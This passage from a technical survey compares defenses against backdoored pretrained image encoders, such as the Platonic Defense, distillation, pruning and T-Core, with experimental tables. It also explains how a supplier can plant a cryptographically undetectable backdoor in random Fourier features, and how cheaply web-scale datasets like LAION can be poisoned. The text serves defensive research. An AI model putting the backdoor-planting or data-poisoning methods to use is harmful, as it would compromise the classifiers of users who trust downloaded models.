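*The Platonic Defense* compares the suspect encoder's features with those of two trusted reference encoders, by default DINOv2 and SigLIP 2. Large encoders trained separately tend to agree on which images are similar, so if the suspect encoder places a triggered dog image among the cats, its features should be inconsistent with those of the other two. The defense trains a small network on clean images to score combinations of features from the three encoders. The network learns to give a higher score, called the energy, to features from different images than to features from the same image.

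A second network repairs the features. During training, it receives the suspect encoder's features with added noise, along with the clean reference features, and learns to recover the suspect encoder's features without the noise. At test time, it moves a triggered image's features towards values consistent with the reference features, and the user's classification head classifies the result. Neither network needs labels, examples of the trigger or access to the suspect encoder's weights.

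The repair reduced the average success rate of seven attacks on a self-supervised vision transformer from 99.2% to 3.4% without lowering accuracy on clean images. It also raised accuracy on triggered images from 0.6% to 66.5%. The hardest attack, Noisy Alignment, still succeeded 18.2% of the time.

*The Platonic Defense* proves that mismatched features have a higher average energy than matching ones, by at least the amount of information that the suspect and reference features share. In the proof, the mismatched features come from a randomly chosen clean image. A real attacker could choose a target that resembles the images to be disguised, so the proof does not guarantee detection of a particular backdoor.

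The references also have to be clean. In a test with four references, the repair kept attack success at 0% when all four were clean. These are some of the results when the attack also affected one or more references:

| Affected references | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 0% |
| DINOv2 | 59.0% | 0% |
| SigLIP 2 | 32.7% | 25.7% |
| DINOv2 and AIMv2 | 49.5% | 0% |
| DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 | 4.3% | 70.3% |
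| All four | 0% | 100% |

The repair evidently depended heavily on SigLIP 2, so adding references does not ensure that a clean majority prevails.

A user who already trusts DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 could use one of them as the encoder instead. The comparison is most useful when the suspect encoder has abilities that the trusted ones lack, for example because its publisher trained it on medical scans. But general-purpose encoders may then represent the images too poorly for the comparison to be reliable. The experiments used ordinary photographs and did not test this case.

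### Cleaning by distillation or pruning

Distillation trains a new encoder, the student, to reproduce the suspect encoder's features on clean images. Since those images contain no trigger, the student should learn the useful features without the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues tested a version for self-supervised encoders, using a fifth of the user's dataset with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the BadEncoder attack's success rate from 98.9% to 12.3%, but it also reduced accuracy from 70.6% to 51.8%. On the house-number dataset SVHN, the DRUPE attack still succeeded 50.1% of the time after distillation. Many SVHN images contain stray digits, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that such noise lets the backdoor pass to the student.

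*Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called MIMIC. It estimates which layers of the suspect encoder hold the useful information and distils from those into a randomly initialized student. MIMIC needs little clean data, but like any distillation, it requires the user to train a complete encoder. For a model as large as the largest DINOv3, that would defeat the purpose of downloading it.

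Pruning requires less work, and channel-wise Lipschitz pruning needs no data. It removes the channels (a network's individual feature detectors) whose weights allow the largest changes in output, on the assumption that a backdoor depends on them. Zhang and colleagues found that this assumption held for a classifier trained end to end on poisoned labels, but not for an encoder backdoored with DRUPE. As they pruned more of the encoder's channels, accuracy and attack success fell almost together, and no setting gave a model that was both accurate and safe.

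### T-Core

Zhang and colleagues designed the Trusted Core framework (T-Core) for users who trust neither the encoder nor the labelled data. It searches for a few samples and channels that are very probably clean and builds the classifier from them, whereas most defenses search for poison.

#### Finding clean samples

T-Core first trains a head on all the data with the encoder frozen, then compares each sample's position in several layers of the network. It groups the samples of each class in each of these layers and keeps only those that fall in the largest group in all of them. For each remaining sample, it counts the neighbours of the same class that stay close in all these layers, and it takes the 1% of each class with the highest counts as seeds. A typical dog image should stay near the same other dog images throughout the network, while a falsely labelled image is likely to have different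 neighbours in different layers.

The seeds contained no poison in 212 of 225 combinations of dataset, attack and poisoning rate. Most of the exceptions were on SVHN.

The next step enlarges the seed set. T-Core trains the head on the untrusted samples with their given labels and on the trusted samples with random wrong labels, minimising

λ · loss(untrusted samples, given labels) + (1 − λ) · loss(trusted samples, wrong labels).

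Training on the wrong labels makes the head worse at classifying ordinary images, so the loss rises on clean samples that resemble the seeds. Searching for poison among the samples with the lowest loss had failed with a frozen encoder, because many clean samples also have low loss. But the samples with the highest loss were almost all clean, so T-Core adds these to the trusted set. After several rounds on CIFAR-10, a trusted set of 10,000 images contained at most 7 poisoned images under each of seven attacks.

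#### Filtering the encoder

T-Core then uses the trusted samples to decide which channels to keep:

1. Change only the settings of the encoder's normalisation layers, less than 1% of its weights, until the classifier performs badly on the whole dataset.
2. Give every channel a multiplier between 0 and 1, and adjust the multipliers to restore accuracy on the trusted samples.
3. Go back to the original weights, keep the roughly 90% of channels with the highest multipliers, and reset the others to random values.

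A channel that contributes mainly to the backdoor does little to restore accuracy on clean images, so it should receive a low multiplier. The user then trains the reset channels together with a new head. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success, in percent, for encoder backdoors when all the user's labels were correct.

| Attack and task | No defense | Low-scoring channels removed, only the head trained | Reset channels trained too |
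|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, STL-10 | 76.6 / 98.5 | 64.5 / 0.0 | 76.3 / 0.9 |
| BadEncoder, GTSRB | 80.8 / 99.6 | 63.7 / 1.1 | 90.1 / 0.4 |
| BadEncoder, CIFAR-10 | 70.6 / 98.9 | 61.1 / 1.4 | 66.6 / 2.9 |
| DRUPE, CIFAR-10 | 71.1 / 80.5 | 61.2 / 3.6 | 73.4 / 0.9 |
| CorruptEncoder, ImageNet-10 | 82.4 / 58.5 | 63.6 / 2.6 | 84.5 / 0.4 |

Removing the channels was enough to stop the attacks, but it lowered accuracy by about 10 to 19 points. Training the reset channels recovered most or all of the loss, and on traffic signs it raised accuracy above that of the undefended encoder. That gain probably comes from adapting part of the encoder to the task, so a fair comparison would also train an equal part of the undefended encoder.

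#### Growing the trusted set

When the labels are untrusted, T-Core first trains on the trusted samples alone, then gradually adds others. It adds the samples with the lowest loss, at first equally from every class and later from the whole dataset. Towards the end, it trains a temporary copy of the model on the remaining samples for one pass and adds those whose loss fell least, on the assumption that poison is easier to learn than difficult clean images. It stops when the training set includes 90% of the dataset.

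In their hardest test, Zhang and colleagues used two independent attackers, one who had backdoored the encoder and one who had poisoned the dataset with a different trigger. Both attacks usually ended with success rates below 10%. One exception was BadNets on STL-10 with a DRUPE encoder, where the success rate fell from 75.2% to 10.9%. Accuracy fell from about 70% to between 63% and 68% on CIFAR-10, but rose to between 81% and 94% on traffic signs.

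T-Core trains up to a tenth of the encoder's channels on labels, so it is no longer linear probing. A false label in the trusted set can change those channels. The user also can't compute the features once and store them, since they change during training.

T-Core assumes that clean samples outnumber poisoned ones in every class, and in its sifting tests poison made up at most 30% of the target class. In Sabolić and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, the target label had ten times as many poisoned images as genuine ones. At that ratio, the largest group in the target class could be poison, and T-Core would then select its seeds from that group.

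### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

All these tools look for traces that known attacks leave. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a supplier can hide a backdoor in a frozen feature map so that no efficient test can detect it, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

The construction uses random Fourier features, a standard way to let a linear classifier learn curved boundaries. Feature i of an input x is

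φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)),

where the entries of gᵢ are random numbers from a normal distribution and bᵢ is a random offset. Nobody trains these features. The user trains only a linear head, which predicts one of two classes from the sign of Σ wᵢφᵢ(x).

A dishonest supplier first chooses a secret vector k, the key, and then draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · k is very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or 2.5. Adding k to an input moves every cosine by half a turn:

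φᵢ(x + k) ≈ −φᵢ(x).

If gᵢ · x + bᵢ = 0.1, for example, the feature is cos(36°) = 0.81. Adding 2.5 to the 0.1 changes the feature to −0.81. Since all the features change sign, the weighted sum does too, and the prediction flips. This works for any weights w, however carefully the user trains the head and however clean the labels are.

With more than two classes and no intercepts, flipping the sign of every feature would reverse the ranking of the classes. The classifier would predict the class that originally scored lowest, so the attacker could cause an error but would have little control over the predicted label.

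#### Why the user cannot detect it

The vectors gᵢ form an ordinary random cloud in every direction except along k, where they lie in thin parallel layers. Anyone who knows k can easily see the layers, but telling the layered cloud from an ordinary one without k is the continuous learning-with-errors problem. Earlier work proved this as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. The guarantee holds even if the user can inspect every weight and all the training data.

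Proof that the supplier ran the correct algorithm on the correct data would not help either, because the supplier manipulates only the random numbers. Users can prevent the attack by drawing the random numbers themselves, which takes almost no computation for these features. Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest adding noise to the inputs, but this works only if the noise is larger than the trigger, and it can lower accuracy.

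The backdoor's trigger is the same vector k for every input, so anyone who obtains an input both with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to recover k and use the backdoor too.

#### A working implementation

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the construction with two ordinary Python libraries. Their main test used inputs of 64 numbers, 1,200 random features and a key with 10 nonzero entries. The backdoored model's clean accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 68.4% for a model without a backdoor.

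At first, the key flipped only 86.9% of predictions because the products gᵢ · k were not close enough to half-integers, and these small errors added up over 1,200 features. A stricter setting raised the rate to 99.8–99.9%. None of six statistical tests on the weights and outputs found a significant difference from a clean model.

These tests check for general irregularities, not for a hidden direction. Collins and colleagues also point out that nobody has shown that the problem is hard at such small sizes, so passing the tests is weak evidence that the backdoor is undetectable there.

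The trigger was also large relative to the input at this scale. The key had length 6.3, while an input of 64 numbers with unit variance has length about 8. A random vector used in place of the key flipped 49% of predictions, so a change of this size disrupts the classifier even without the backdoor. In the theory, the trigger becomes small relative to the input only as the number of dimensions grows.

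#### Learned encoders

The proof does not apply directly to encoders such as DINOv3, whose weights are trained. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor hidden in random starting weights could survive training. If the lattice assumption holds, their result still shows that no efficient test can work for every possible frozen encoder.

A second construction works on any classifier, including one built on a learned encoder. It adds a small circuit that changes the output when part of the input, such as the lowest bits of some pixels, contains a valid digital signature. Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently find an input that activates the circuit, even by studying the weights. The same circuit could presumably replace an encoder's features, and a trigger search like DECREE would then fail.

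The proof does not guarantee that the circuit is hidden, so an expert examining the network might notice an unexplained component. Comparing the network's features with those of trusted encoders could also reveal the alteration when the attacker uses the trigger, but could not reveal the backdoor beforehand.

### Backdoors and tampering in public models

At least one public encoder has contained a backdoor that nobody seems to have planted. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) reports a natural trigger in CC3M, a public collection of about three million captioned images, and in an OpenCLIP model trained on it. A visual pattern that keeps appearing with the same kind of caption can have much the same effect as deliberate poison, so a publisher can release a backdoored encoder without knowing it.

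Deliberately poisoning web data is also affordable. Many large image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses, so whoever buys an expired domain on the list controls the images that later users download from that domain. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that $60 would have been enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Carlini and Terzis had already planted backdoors in CLIP-style models by poisoning 0.01% of a smaller dataset.

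The best-known incidents on model hubs involve ordinary malware. In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face, the largest hub, that could run malicious code on a user's computer when loaded. File formats that store only numbers, such as safetensors, prevent this, but they do not remove an encoder backdoor, because the backdoor is stored in the model's numerical weights. Malware scans do not examine the features a model produces, so they provide little evidence of how common encoder backdoors are.

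Much of the research on frozen encoders uses a few families, mainly CLIP, DINO and SigLIP. If ordinary users also choose from these families, many people will examine the same files and may notice a problem, but one compromised release would affect many classifiers.

### What a signature proves

Model signing lets users detect whether model files were changed after the publisher signed them. The publisher computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model files and signs it with a private key, and the user checks the signature with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies published *AI Data Security*, which recommends digital signatures and records of where training data came from.

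A valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. It stops a stranger from adding a backdoor to a popular encoder and passing the result off as the original. This is a realistic threat, because attacks such as BadEncoder and TransTroj start from a clean public encoder. But the user has to know which key belongs to the publisher, since a stranger can sign a modified model with a different key.

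A signature does not prove that the training images were clean or that the publisher is honest. The OpenCLIP model with the natural trigger would pass a signature check, and so would random features from a dishonest supplier. Fingerprints of the training images can reveal whether an image changed after the dataset's creators listed it, which counters attackers who buy expired domains to swap the images. Fingerprints do not help if the image was already poisoned when its fingerprint was made.

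### Training an encoder on trusted data instead

A user who trains an encoder on a trusted collection does not depend on a publisher's honesty and can keep the weights private. For small encoders, this may also give better accuracy than repairing a suspicious download. The in-house ResNet-18 in the decoupling experiments reached about 82% on CIFAR-10 with a linear head, while T-Core reached 63% to 68% with backdoored encoders of the same size. The comparison is rough because the in-house encoder was trained on CIFAR-10 images and the others on STL-10. Training the in-house encoder took only a few hours on one GPU.

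Large public encoders are harder to replace, because few users have enough trusted images or computing power to train a comparable one. Collecting more images from the web would not solve the problem, because an encoder trained on them could acquire the same kind of accidental backdoor as the OpenCLIP model.
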